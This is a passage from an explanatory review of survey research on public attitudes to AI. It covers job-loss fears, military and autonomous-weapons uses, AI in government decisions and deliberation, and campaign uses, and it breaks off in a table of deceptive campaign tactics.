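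The first figure, from Fortune (2026), was 15 per cent in 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the second rose by seven points in a year. It was 13 per cent in 2017, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency that relayed Gallup's results. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults between 3 and 24 August. Among those aged 18 to 44, 34 per cent were worried, compared with 19 per cent of older people.

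The Reuters/Ipsos figure (Konduparty, 2026) is the highest partly because the question covers more jobs. Someone who feels secure at work may worry about a spouse or a grown-up child, and a retired person can also say yes. When the same pollster asked about people in general in August 2025, 71 per cent of 4,446 adults feared that AI could put people out of work permanently (Ticong, 2025, *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss*).

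The Annenberg figure understates how worried people are about their own jobs, because 30 per cent of the respondents were not working, some of them because they had retired. Among those who were working, about 41 per cent were worried, and in the 30 to 49 age group nearly half were.

### Why are people calmer about their own job?

People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country and still feel safe in their own. If AI eliminates 20 jobs in a country with 100 workers, all 100 can correctly expect fewer jobs, and 80 can correctly expect to keep theirs. Pew also asks about the next 20 years, while Gallup's question on job elimination covers only five. A difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't prove that anyone is mistaken.

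Still, people may underestimate their own risk. One possible reason is that people tend to think misfortune happens to others. Another is that they know their own job in detail, including the parts a machine would do badly, but know other people's jobs mainly from the news, which covers layoffs more than jobs that carry on as before.

An older American survey, which The Verge described in 2018, fits the first explanation well. Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought that within 50 years automation would take over "much" of the work humans do, yet 80 per cent thought their own job would still exist. These two views are hard to reconcile, although a job can survive even if machines do much of its work.

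Optimism does not fully explain workers' fears for their own jobs, which are also related to how exposed those jobs are to AI. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis combined four waves of Gallup surveys of employed adults between 2023 and early 2026 with a measure of how many tasks in each occupation a generative AI model can do at least as well as a human. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear losing their job, and the difference began to widen in early 2026. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to have this fear as people who used it a few times a month or year. Workers seem to draw on what they know about their own work when they judge this risk.

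The Annenberg data support this less clearly. Among respondents with a job, about 42 per cent of heavy AI users were worried, compared with 39 per cent of light users and 46 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month. The last group included only about 110 working respondents, so its higher figure could easily be due to chance, but heavy users clearly weren't twice as likely to be worried as everyone else. The surveys may disagree partly because Annenberg asked about worry and included shorter hours, while Gallup asked respondents how likely their job was to disappear.

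Workers' fear of losing their jobs may also reflect how they see their employer. In Makridis's study, those who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were six to seven points less likely to fear displacement. The study followed the same workers over time, so a permanently cheerful temperament can't explain the result. However, a bad few months at a company could explain it, because they might make staff feel both less respected and less secure.

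There is only indirect evidence on the role of news. In the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent of heavy AI users, 59 per cent of light users and 58 per cent of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on employment and jobs. Their views of the economy differed much more, with 28 per cent of heavy users expecting a positive impact, against 8 per cent of non-users. Heavy users and non-users should have differed on jobs too if people judged the national job market by their own experience with AI. News coverage that reaches everyone could explain the similar views on jobs, but so could the simple idea that machines replace workers.

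The evidence suggests that workers judge the risk to their jobs partly from what they know about those jobs. Optimism may still lower everyone's estimate by a similar amount, which would leave the difference between exposed and sheltered occupations unchanged. But optimism can't easily explain why the share of workers who fear obsolescence doubled between 2017 and 2026, unless people became less optimistic.

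A better test would ask workers how likely they are to lose their job to AI within five years, and how likely a typical person in the same occupation is to lose theirs. Workers who rely on knowledge of the work should give similar answers, unless they have a particular reason to feel safer than their colleagues. If they are optimistic about themselves, they should give a lower figure for their own job. Researchers could check five years later who had been right.

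### Who will receive the gains?

In May 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, according to *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast*. Some of them may expect no gains at all, while others may expect large gains for only a few people. The CivicScience result on growth suggests that the second group is sizeable, as does the earlier finding that people expect companies to profit from generative AI but seldom expect higher wages.

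Higher earners are more likely to expect AI to improve their jobs. In a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, reported by Semafor, a third of American workers expected this. The share was four in ten among those earning $100,000 or more and 19 per cent among those earning less than $50,000. Groundwork campaigns on economic inequality, but Gallup found a similar divide in who uses AI now. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that employees who use AI say they work faster and more creatively, and that they are more likely than others to have had a good job already.

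This makes the growth statement in the five-domain battery harder to interpret. A cleaner who thinks AI will enrich software companies and their shareholders can agree that it will bring strong growth without expecting to gain from that growth, or even seeing it as a benefit. Their agreement still counts as perceiving a benefit.

### Did job fears matter in the 2026 midterms?

Polls from the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 give little sign that fear of losing jobs to AI was a leading concern. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Most were worried about petrol and grocery prices. The economy had also ranked first in a Pew survey a month earlier (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms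 for All Voters*, 2026).

A survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, compared the issues more directly and put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Yet Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans held that view in an AP-NORC poll from October. Many people seem uneasy about AI without putting it near the top of their political concerns.

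Some voters who chose "the economy" may have been thinking of AI and jobs, and an issue can change a few votes without being anyone's first priority. Comparing the votes of worried and unworried people also wouldn't show whether worry about AI changed anyone's vote, because the worried would tend to vote Democratic anyway. In the Annenberg survey, 35 per cent of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans were worried about their own job or hours. Researchers would need to follow the same voters through the campaign and see whether those who became more afraid for their jobs also changed their vote.

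## Does AI make people feel safer or less safe from war?

AI seems to make people feel slightly less safe from war, though the evidence is indirect. The closest measure is the pair of security statements in the five-domain survey. Both Americans and Germans agreed somewhat more that military AI can lead to an unintended conflict than that it will give their armed forces better defences.

These two expectations are compatible. Better air defences may deter an attacker, but the same automated systems may mistake a radar error for a missile and start a war that nobody wanted. The statement about benefits also covers only the respondent's own forces, while the one about escalation covers any country's, so people can trust their own military with AI and still fear what others will do with it.

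Most other research in this area is about which military uses of AI people will accept. Acceptance is only a rough guide to how safe people feel, because someone may accept a weapon that frightens them if they think their country needs it.

### Six military uses of AI

In their nine-country survey of early 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked people to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses don't involve lethal force: analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes during combat, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses are identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Within each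 set, the researchers intended each use to give AI a larger share of the decision than the one before.

| Country | Satellite images | Evacuation routes | Jamming drones | Air strike targets | Attack options | Destruction without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
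| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| US | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| UK | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Average | 5.27 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 |

Fully autonomous lethal force scored lowest in every country, but its mean fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the UK. The other five uses scored close together. People rated AI that picks targets for air strikes almost as highly as AI that jams enemy radios, although only the first is meant to kill. On average, the three lethal uses scored 0.35 points below the other three, but only 0.19 points below when the fully autonomous system is excluded. People seem to mind AI's part in killing much more when no human makes the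 final decision.

The survey has only one example of each combination of lethality and automation, so other details may have affected the ratings. Evacuation routes save lives, for instance, and the sentence about jamming drones doesn't specify whether a person supervises them. The autonomous system is also defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to matter more for an offensive weapon.

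Respondents' moral views were much stricter than these ratings. Mean agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. In Spain, mean agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable was 5.71, yet the autonomous defence system scored 4.87 for appropriateness. Many Spaniards probably agreed at least somewhat with both positions. Some may make an exception for defence, or have pictured "enemy units" as empty vehicles. Others may not have noticed that the two questions were about much the same thing.

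An older poll, from December 2018, found that 61 per cent of people in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, paid for the poll. In China, 60 per cent were opposed and 32 per cent in favour, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Chinese respondents in 2026 gave the autonomous defence system a mean of 4.98, well above the midpoint. Opinion may have softened since 2018, but the earlier question was about weapons that choose and attack targets in war, so the wording could explain much of the gap.

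### How far to trust the country means

In the table, support for military AI is highest in China and Taiwan and lowest in Britain, but comparing countries this way is valid only if people with the same attitude would give the same answers in each. Jungherr and colleagues tested this by fitting a statistical model to the answers from all nine countries, then requiring more and more of the model to be identical across them. When they required people with the same attitude to give the same average answers, the fit of a single six-item score fell by 0.015, more than the usual tolerance of 0.010. With separate scores for lethal and non-lethal uses, it fell by 0.009, just within the tolerance, which is why the researchers call the country means approximate.

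Support varies much more within countries than between them, with differences between countries accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation.

The means may also be slightly too high because 1,097 of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses. These people were more often older, female and less educated, and they objected more strongly to lethal autonomy. Their ratings would probably have lowered support a little, at least for the autonomous system.

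Nearly all the answers also predate the most prominent recent use of military AI, in the US-Israeli war on Iran. That war began on 28 February 2026, two days before the survey ended. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, and that civilians died.

### Who supports military AI?

Jungherr and colleagues compared three explanations for people's views of military AI. People may judge it as they judge AI in general, killer robots, or military force. The researchers put measures of all three into one regression, along with age, gender, education, country, and views of the international order and the major powers. The table shows how many points higher or lower people rated military AI for each additional point on a predictor, with the other predictors held constant. Brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

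| Predictor | All six uses | Fully autonomous lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.56) |
| Hawkishness | 0.17 (0.15 to 0.19) | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.19) |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) | −0.13 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

Perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor of what people thought of AI on the battlefield, even though the survey's questions about benefits covered only civilian uses. This fits the earlier finding that a German's answer about one domain is a good guide to their answers about the others.

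Hawkishness, the willingness to accept military force, came second. The researchers measured it with four statements, including one that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. Hawks and doves differed less over the fully autonomous system than over the six uses together.

Moral opposition made no detectable difference to support for the six uses combined. When the researchers analysed lethal and non-lethal uses separately, moral opponents were slightly less supportive of the lethal ones (−0.06) and very slightly more supportive of the non-lethal ones (0.03). People who object to killer robots on principle therefore don't seem to object to military AI in general.

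Trust in particular countries was linked to support for military AI only in some places. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but support rose by less than 0.05 points for each point of distrust. Americans and Britons who trusted the United States were also more supportive. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, not even in Taiwan.

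The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show that hopes for AI cause support for military AI. Both views may instead come from the same news or from general confidence in technology.

### Why do people who see more risk support military AI more?

Jungherr and colleagues found that among people who expect equal benefit from AI and are equally hawkish, those who see more risk in AI tend to be slightly more supportive of its military use. They had predicted the opposite. Moving from the bottom to the top of the risk scale, a difference of six points, would add only 0.6 points of support.

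The researchers' first explanation is strategic necessity, as in a security dilemma, where each country arms itself because it can't be sure what the others will do. Somebody who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their country can't leave it to its rivals. This would explain why fear of AI and support for military AI can go together, but it fits only some of the risks in the survey. A fear that unchecked AI threatens humanity could plausibly make someone want their own country to have the technology first, but it is hard to see why a fear of unemployment would. Strategic necessity should also matter more in Taiwan or Finland, which have threatening neighbours, than in Spain, yet the link between perceived risk and support was fairly similar across the nine countries.

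The second explanation is familiarity. People who know more about AI may see both more good and more harm in it, as the better-informed Americans did in the 2020 survey by Calice, Bao and colleagues. A high risk rating may then mainly mean that someone thinks AI is important. But the regression already compares people who expect the same benefits, so familiarity would have to raise support in some other way. It might make military AI seem ordinary, for example to someone who knows that armies already use software to search satellite images. Jungherr and colleagues didn't measure how much respondents knew about AI, so they couldn't test this.

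Some people may also tend to choose high numbers on rating scales. Confidence in the international order also predicted more support for military AI (0.10), again the opposite of what the researchers expected, and this habit would produce both results. It could also hide part of the effect of moral opposition, because opponents had to choose high numbers to express their opposition and low numbers to reject the weapons. But the questions about benefits should already account for much of this habit, and trust in major powers, also rated from 1 to 7, did not predict more support for the six uses.

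None of the three explanations is clearly right. Strategic necessity is the easiest to test, because researchers can tell some respondents what other countries are doing and see whether their views change.

### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe tried something close to this in their 2018 survey. All 2,000 respondents read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race and investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group read nothing more. The other respondents read one of three short news articles:

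- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The risk article warned that the race could increase the danger of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

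On average, people weakly agreed with both more investment and cooperation. Those who wanted more investment were hardly less likely to want cooperation (a correlation of −0.05). The correlation was −0.12 among people who read the risk article, according to the Center for the Governance of AI, so they may have seen slightly more conflict between the two policies.

The risk article was also the only one that changed people's policy views. It reduced agreement with more military investment but did not detectably raise agreement with cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27 per cent in one place and call it slight in another, so its size is especially uncertain. The reduction may also be a chance result. With three articles and two policies, there were six tests, and even if no article had any effect, the usual statistical threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about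 a quarter of the time. The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning and had no detectable effect.

The nationalist article may have failed because everyone, including the control group, had already read that China was investing billions. A better test of strategic necessity would give that information to only some respondents.

In *AI on the Battlefield* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel report such a test with 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased their support for such weapons. This is direct evidence that people can become more willing to accept these weapons at home when other countries develop them, which the nine-country survey could only suggest. Fear of an enemy is unlikely to be the whole reason, because hearing about allies' weapons also increased support. People may also take an ally's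 programme as a sign that the weapons work, or that decent countries consider them acceptable.

Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. As in 2018, Americans seem to want both weapons and limits on them. These views are consistent if they want their country to be armed until there is an agreement.

### Does opposition to autonomous weapons depend on how well they work?

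In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. The result mattered to campaigners because the Martens Clause of the Hague Convention appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the law of war has no specific rule. If most people find these weapons abhorrent, that could be an argument for a ban.

Michael Horowitz then tested how firm the opposition was. Without any context, 48 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them (Carpenter, 2016, *How not to measure the public conscience*). Other respondents read scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops, or in which they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary (Horowitz, 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*).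 Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim that the weapons violate the public conscience. He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, but their answers without context resembled those in Carpenter's survey.

Carpenter objected that the scenarios mentioned possible advantages but no disadvantages, such as civilian deaths or malfunctioning robots. People also become more willing to accept torture if a survey tells them that it works, but few would conclude that those people have no moral objection to it. Horowitz replied that the experiment tested whether opposition would persist when people heard favourable arguments, and that unfavourable arguments would probably increase opposition.

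Carpenter is right that the experiment can't show what people believe as a matter of conscience. But it shows that part of the opposition to the weapons depends on what people assume about them, so supporters of a ban may lose that part if a government argues that the weapons would save soldiers' lives.

Later experiments tested disadvantages of autonomous weapons that earlier ones had left out. *Algorithmic Aversion* examined three objections among 999 Americans: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody would clearly be responsible for the harm, and that it is undignified for a machine to kill a person. Support depended on how error-prone people believed the weapons were. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk of hitting the wrong targets. Respondents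 reacted similarly in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China.

Rosendorf and colleagues also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which made no significant difference. Many earlier experiments had used terrorists, which could have made autonomous weapons look more popular than they are. Given this result, that seems less of a concern, at least in these four countries.

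## Do people think AI will make government more capable or take control from them?

Many people expect AI to make government more capable and also to take control from them. In the five-domain survey, the two items on state capacity pair a benefit, better planning and crisis management, with a risk, losing control over our lives. For example, software that processes tax returns can speed up refunds and catch honest mistakes, but if it flags a return as fraudulent, there may be no official who can explain why. A government that wants to predict who will need help also has to collect more data on everyone, which looks a lot like surveillance to some people.

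### More trust and less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested whether the same information could produce both reactions. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific. Each read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and judging the risk of releasing a defendant on bail.

Each description came in one of five versions, chosen at random. The first explained how people do the work now. The second described AI doing it and emphasised the advantages. The other three repeated those advantages but each added a different problem: the state could become dependent on AI and lose its human expertise, humans might be unable to challenge AI's decisions, or nobody could see how AI reaches them.

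People who read only about the advantages of AI trusted government more, on average, than those who read about human officials (3.71 compared with 3.21). They also felt a greater loss of control (about 4.50 compared with 4.14, on a scale from 1 to 7). Adding any one of the three problems raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below its level in the version about human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

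The rise in trust is hard to interpret. The trust score gave equal weight to agreement that the government makes quick and good decisions and agreement that it always acts in citizens' best interests. If the first accounts for most of the rise, people thought the government more capable but no better intentioned. No group read about human officials delivering the same improvements, so some of the rise may also be a reaction to better service rather than to AI.

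The finding that people felt less in control is most convincing for the version that only praised AI. People who had just read that humans may be unable to challenge a decision may have been repeating the description when they agreed that forces beyond their control make the decisions. The favourable version contained no such warning, yet its readers still felt less in control.

Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success". They borrow from principal-agent theory, which studies how one party (the principal) delegates tasks to another (the agent) that it can't fully supervise. In their account, governments adopt AI because it works, people like the faster service, and its use spreads. People notice only later that officials can no longer explain, reverse or overrule the systems' decisions. The three warnings stand in for that later awareness. But respondents answered right after reading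 them, so the experiment can't show how long the reaction would last, or whether most people would ever hear about these problems.

### Which decisions will people leave to an algorithm?

Acceptance also depends on what the government is deciding. Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, proposes a theory of when citizens see algorithms in government as legitimate, fair and accurate, and tests it with a series of experiments in a national US survey. It makes two distinctions: whether a decision is meant to help people or to sanction them, and whether the algorithm has to draw conclusions about a group or about an individual. These examples illustrate the four combinations:

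| | About a group or place | About an individual |
|---|---|---|
| To help | Where to install street lights | Who should get food stamps |
| To sanction | Where to send police patrols | Whether to release a prisoner on parole |

Raviv found that, across quite different policy areas, people were more willing to accept algorithms that help people than ones that sanction them, and algorithms that judge groups than ones that judge individuals. Algorithms used for street lights should therefore meet the least resistance, and those used for parole the most. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, where Raviv was a postdoctoral researcher, Americans strongly oppose relying on AI in decisions about punishment.

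Raviv's dissertation on the same subject won an award from the American Political Science Association. The citation, in *Shir Raviv Receives the 2025 Harold D. Lasswell Award* (2025), explains that people judge these systems largely by how accurate and fair they seem. This helps explain both distinctions. An algorithm predicts what a prisoner will do from what similar prisoners have done, so it may be right on average and still wrong about this prisoner. Many people also think it unfair to keep someone locked up because of how others behaved. A wrong prediction about street lights does far less harm.

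However, AI in a programme that helps people can also be used to penalise them. In the Netherlands, an algorithm that checked child benefit claims led to false fraud accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. People who accept AI in welfare offices may be picturing faster payments rather than fraud investigations.

In the British experiment, reading about AI's advantages raised trust and weakened the sense of control for bail as well as for taxes and welfare. This doesn't necessarily contradict Raviv's theory, because Wuttke and colleagues asked how people felt about the government in general after reading about each use. People may object more to AI in bail decisions than in tax offices and still change their view of the government by a similar amount.

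Face recognition doesn't fit the theory neatly either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that the US public supports government use of it mainly for criminal investigations, and much less for monitoring protests. Yet an investigation is about an individual and can end in punishment. Perhaps people accept face recognition there because the software only suggests who a suspect is, and a court still decides on guilt. The same review reports favourable views of AI in disaster response, which does fit the theory, since disaster response helps whole communities.

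People's views also depend on which authority uses the AI. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, described uses of AI in policing to 4,200 people. Respondents clearly preferred its use by local police to its use by national law enforcement, which is consistent with Americans' low confidence in the federal government to manage AI in 2018. Whether the agency had the money and expertise to use the technology made no detectable difference. That is surprising if people care about how capable government is, though respondents may have assumed that any agency buying such a system could run it.

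Procedural safeguards can make people more willing to accept algorithms in government. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev asked 1,213 American adults to judge five proposals each for using algorithms in government programmes. The study was a conjoint experiment, in which several features of each proposal vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. Acceptance rose when people would receive notice and an explanation, could get a hearing, and had a human supervising the system. These safeguards address two of the three problems in the British experiment, that people can't see how AI decides and can't challenge it. They do less about the third, dependence on AI, because a supervisor needs expertise that the state might lose.

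People who see benefits in AI don't necessarily want fewer safeguards. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) report a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI, including predictive policing. They found that perceived benefit drove support for using AI but not attitudes to governing it.

### Would people join a discussion run by AI?

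Governments can also use AI to find out what citizens want. Some already hold deliberations, such as citizens' assemblies, where members of the public discuss a policy question with the help of moderators and background information. AI could let far more people join at once by summarising what thousands of them write. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested whether people would still want to take part if AI were used.

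They showed their 1,850 German respondents descriptions of tasks involved in running such discussions. There were 12 in all:

- two on setting up the discussion (selecting a balanced group of participants and identifying topics)
- four on handling information (summarising contributions, highlighting key arguments, mapping arguments and aggregating opinions)
- three on moderation (checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and analysing tone)
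- three on helping people engage (game-like features, translation and role-play of opposing views)

Each respondent read descriptions of six randomly chosen tasks. In three of these, also chosen at random, AI did the task, and in the other three humans did. About 460 people judged each version of each task. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated five statements about quality, such as whether the process was fair and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

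When people learned that AI and not a human would do the task, their willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) and their rating of quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this kind of drop the AI penalty. Both drops are modest, but the sample was large enough to rule out chance.

The penalty varied by task. People disliked AI for many of the information tasks, where researchers see its greatest promise, but rated it about the same as humans for fact-checking, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch considered harder for AI at the time. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not planned this comparison. Perhaps checking a fact seems impersonal, while summarising a citizen's argument means deciding what that person meant. Because deliberation is supposed to give people a voice, they may want another person to listen.

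The survey's wording and design may have contributed to the penalty. Most descriptions contrasted "AI tools" with "human moderators", and a tool sounds less able to ensure fairness than a moderator. Each respondent also saw both AI and human versions, which encouraged a comparison that someone who receives a single invitation would not make.

### Who is put off by AI?

The size of the penalty depended on people's benefit and risk scores on the five-domain battery. In the statistical model, each extra point of perceived benefit changed the effect of AI on willingness by +0.07, and each extra point of perceived risk changed it by −0.13. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured both scores from their averages, so −0.30 is the effect for an average respondent. If B and R are a person's distances above the average benefit and risk scores, and the person is average in other respects,

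effect of AI on willingness = −0.30 + 0.07 × B − 0.13 × R

For someone one point above average on benefit, the predicted effect is −0.30 + 0.07 = −0.23. For someone one point above average on risk, it is −0.30 − 0.13 = −0.43. The formula also gives predictions for other combinations:

| Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Predicted effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | −0.30 |
| One point above | Average | −0.23 |
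| Average | One point above | −0.43 |
| One point above | One point above | −0.36 |
| One point below | One point below | −0.24 |
| One point above | One point below | −0.10 |
| One point below | One point above | −0.50 |

Suppose Anna expects AI to do much good and much harm, while Ben expects little of either. Anna would be in the fourth row and Ben in the fifth. Anna would view AI more negatively than Ben because perceived risk counts for nearly twice as much as perceived benefit here. For military AI, perceived benefit was by far the stronger predictor.

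Expecting large benefits from AI doesn't quite remove the penalty on its own. A person with the highest benefit score, 7, who saw an average amount of risk would still have a predicted effect of −0.07. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that people with high benefit scores prefer AI-run discussions, but the estimates support this only if those people also see less risk than average or differ in some other way. The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI could develop humour, personality or consciousness, by 0.10 per point. Experience with AI made a small difference (0.03), and general attitudes to technology made none.

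Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry that AI could create a new divide in political participation. Citizens' discussions already struggle to attract people with little interest in politics, and AI might also keep away those who distrust it. The enthusiast and the sceptic in the last two rows of the table differ by 0.40 points, which is as large as the predicted difference between people one point above and one point below average in how much they enjoy hard thinking, a trait known to matter for deliberation. The divide would do the most damage in an assembly about AI, because the people with the strongest objections would be the least likely to attend.

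The worry is based on what people said they would do. Income, education and having young children at home made no detectable difference to willingness in this experiment, although money and time usually help people take part in politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that such constraints matter only when people actually have to take part. Attitudes to AI could also matter more or less when people receive a real invitation.

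### People who tried AI mediation liked it

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, found a much warmer reaction among 5,734 people in the UK who used an AI mediator. Participants wrote their opinions on topics such as immigration and childcare. A language model called the Habermas Machine combined these into possible group statements, which participants ranked and criticised. The model then revised the statements, and participants chose a winner.

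Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and found them clearer, more informative and less biased, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Germans seemed to be put off when AI did certain tasks, including combining opinions.

Both results can be true, because the two studies asked different people different questions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked a cross-section of the public whether they would take part, while Tessler and colleagues asked people who had taken part whether they liked what the AI wrote. Suppose 60 out of 100 people accept an invitation to a discussion run by humans, and only 50 accept one run by AI. If 45 of those 50 enjoy it, most participants are satisfied, but ten fewer people have taken part. A preference of 56 to 44 for the AI's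 statements also means that participants chose the human's statement in many cases.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive, but note that most people will have none when they decide whether to take part. Good experiences may also do little to change people's broader views of AI. In Raviv's field studies, described by the Columbia Data Science Institute, online workers supervised by an algorithm hardly changed their views on AI policy, but information from trusted, non-partisan sources could change people's views considerably.

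It is also unclear what participants liked. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science*, described in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that people may have trusted the AI because they thought it was objective, without understanding its designers' choices. A commentary in Communications of the ACM adds that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect each other more. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence on this from an earlier trial, in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak.

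Researchers could measure both effects by randomly inviting people to a real discussion run by AI or by humans, counting who turns up, and asking everyone about AI before and after.

### What do local officials expect?

The officials who may have to introduce AI share many of the public's fears. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, who were asked what they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050. Eighty-three per cent expected AI to increase surveillance, 64 per cent expected data to become less secure, and 53 per cent expected threats to American democracy. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had also put surveillance at or near the top of their list in 2018. Some officials who expect more surveillance may welcome it, for example to solve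 crimes.

Officials also saw advantages, with 62 per cent expecting AI to be good for innovation and 51 per cent for transport and infrastructure. The transport figure is more relevant to state capacity, since local governments build and maintain roads. Fifty-five per cent thought stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions would benefit the country, in line with the public's unease about AI and punishment. Officials might have to provide the human supervision that makes algorithms more acceptable to the public, but only 30 per cent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their own position, while 52 per cent did not.

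## What do people expect AI to do to elections?

Most Americans expect AI to mislead voters, and many dislike even its routine use in campaigns. But when they learn that a party has used AI to deceive people, their opinion of that party doesn't drop noticeably. Some become more willing to support halting AI development.

The most detailed evidence comes from three American studies that Jungherr and colleagues carried out between April and June 2024 and published in *Political Communication* in 2026. The studies go beyond the two election statements in the five-domain battery by describing specific ways campaigns use AI.

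### Fifteen uses of AI in campaigns

The first study, the survey of 1,199 Americans that also covered growth, jobs and military AI, included 15 uses of AI in three groups: running the campaign, reaching voters and deceiving people. Each respondent rated a random selection, so between 443 and 508 people judged each use. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the use worried them a lot, that it was "not how political campaigns should act", and that it would make politics more interesting and engage more voters.

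The percentages below are the shares of answers above the midpoint of 4.

| Group | Use of AI | Mean worry | Worried | Not how campaigns should act | Would involve more voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Fake social media posts by invented supporters | 5.60 | 76% | 70% | 32% |
| Deception | Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) that flatter a candidate | 5.53 | 72% | 69% | 36% |
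| Deception | Deepfakes that make an opponent look bad | 5.45 | 72% | 68% | 29% |
| Deception | Automated calls posing as the candidate or a volunteer | 5.31 | 69% | 64% | 29% |
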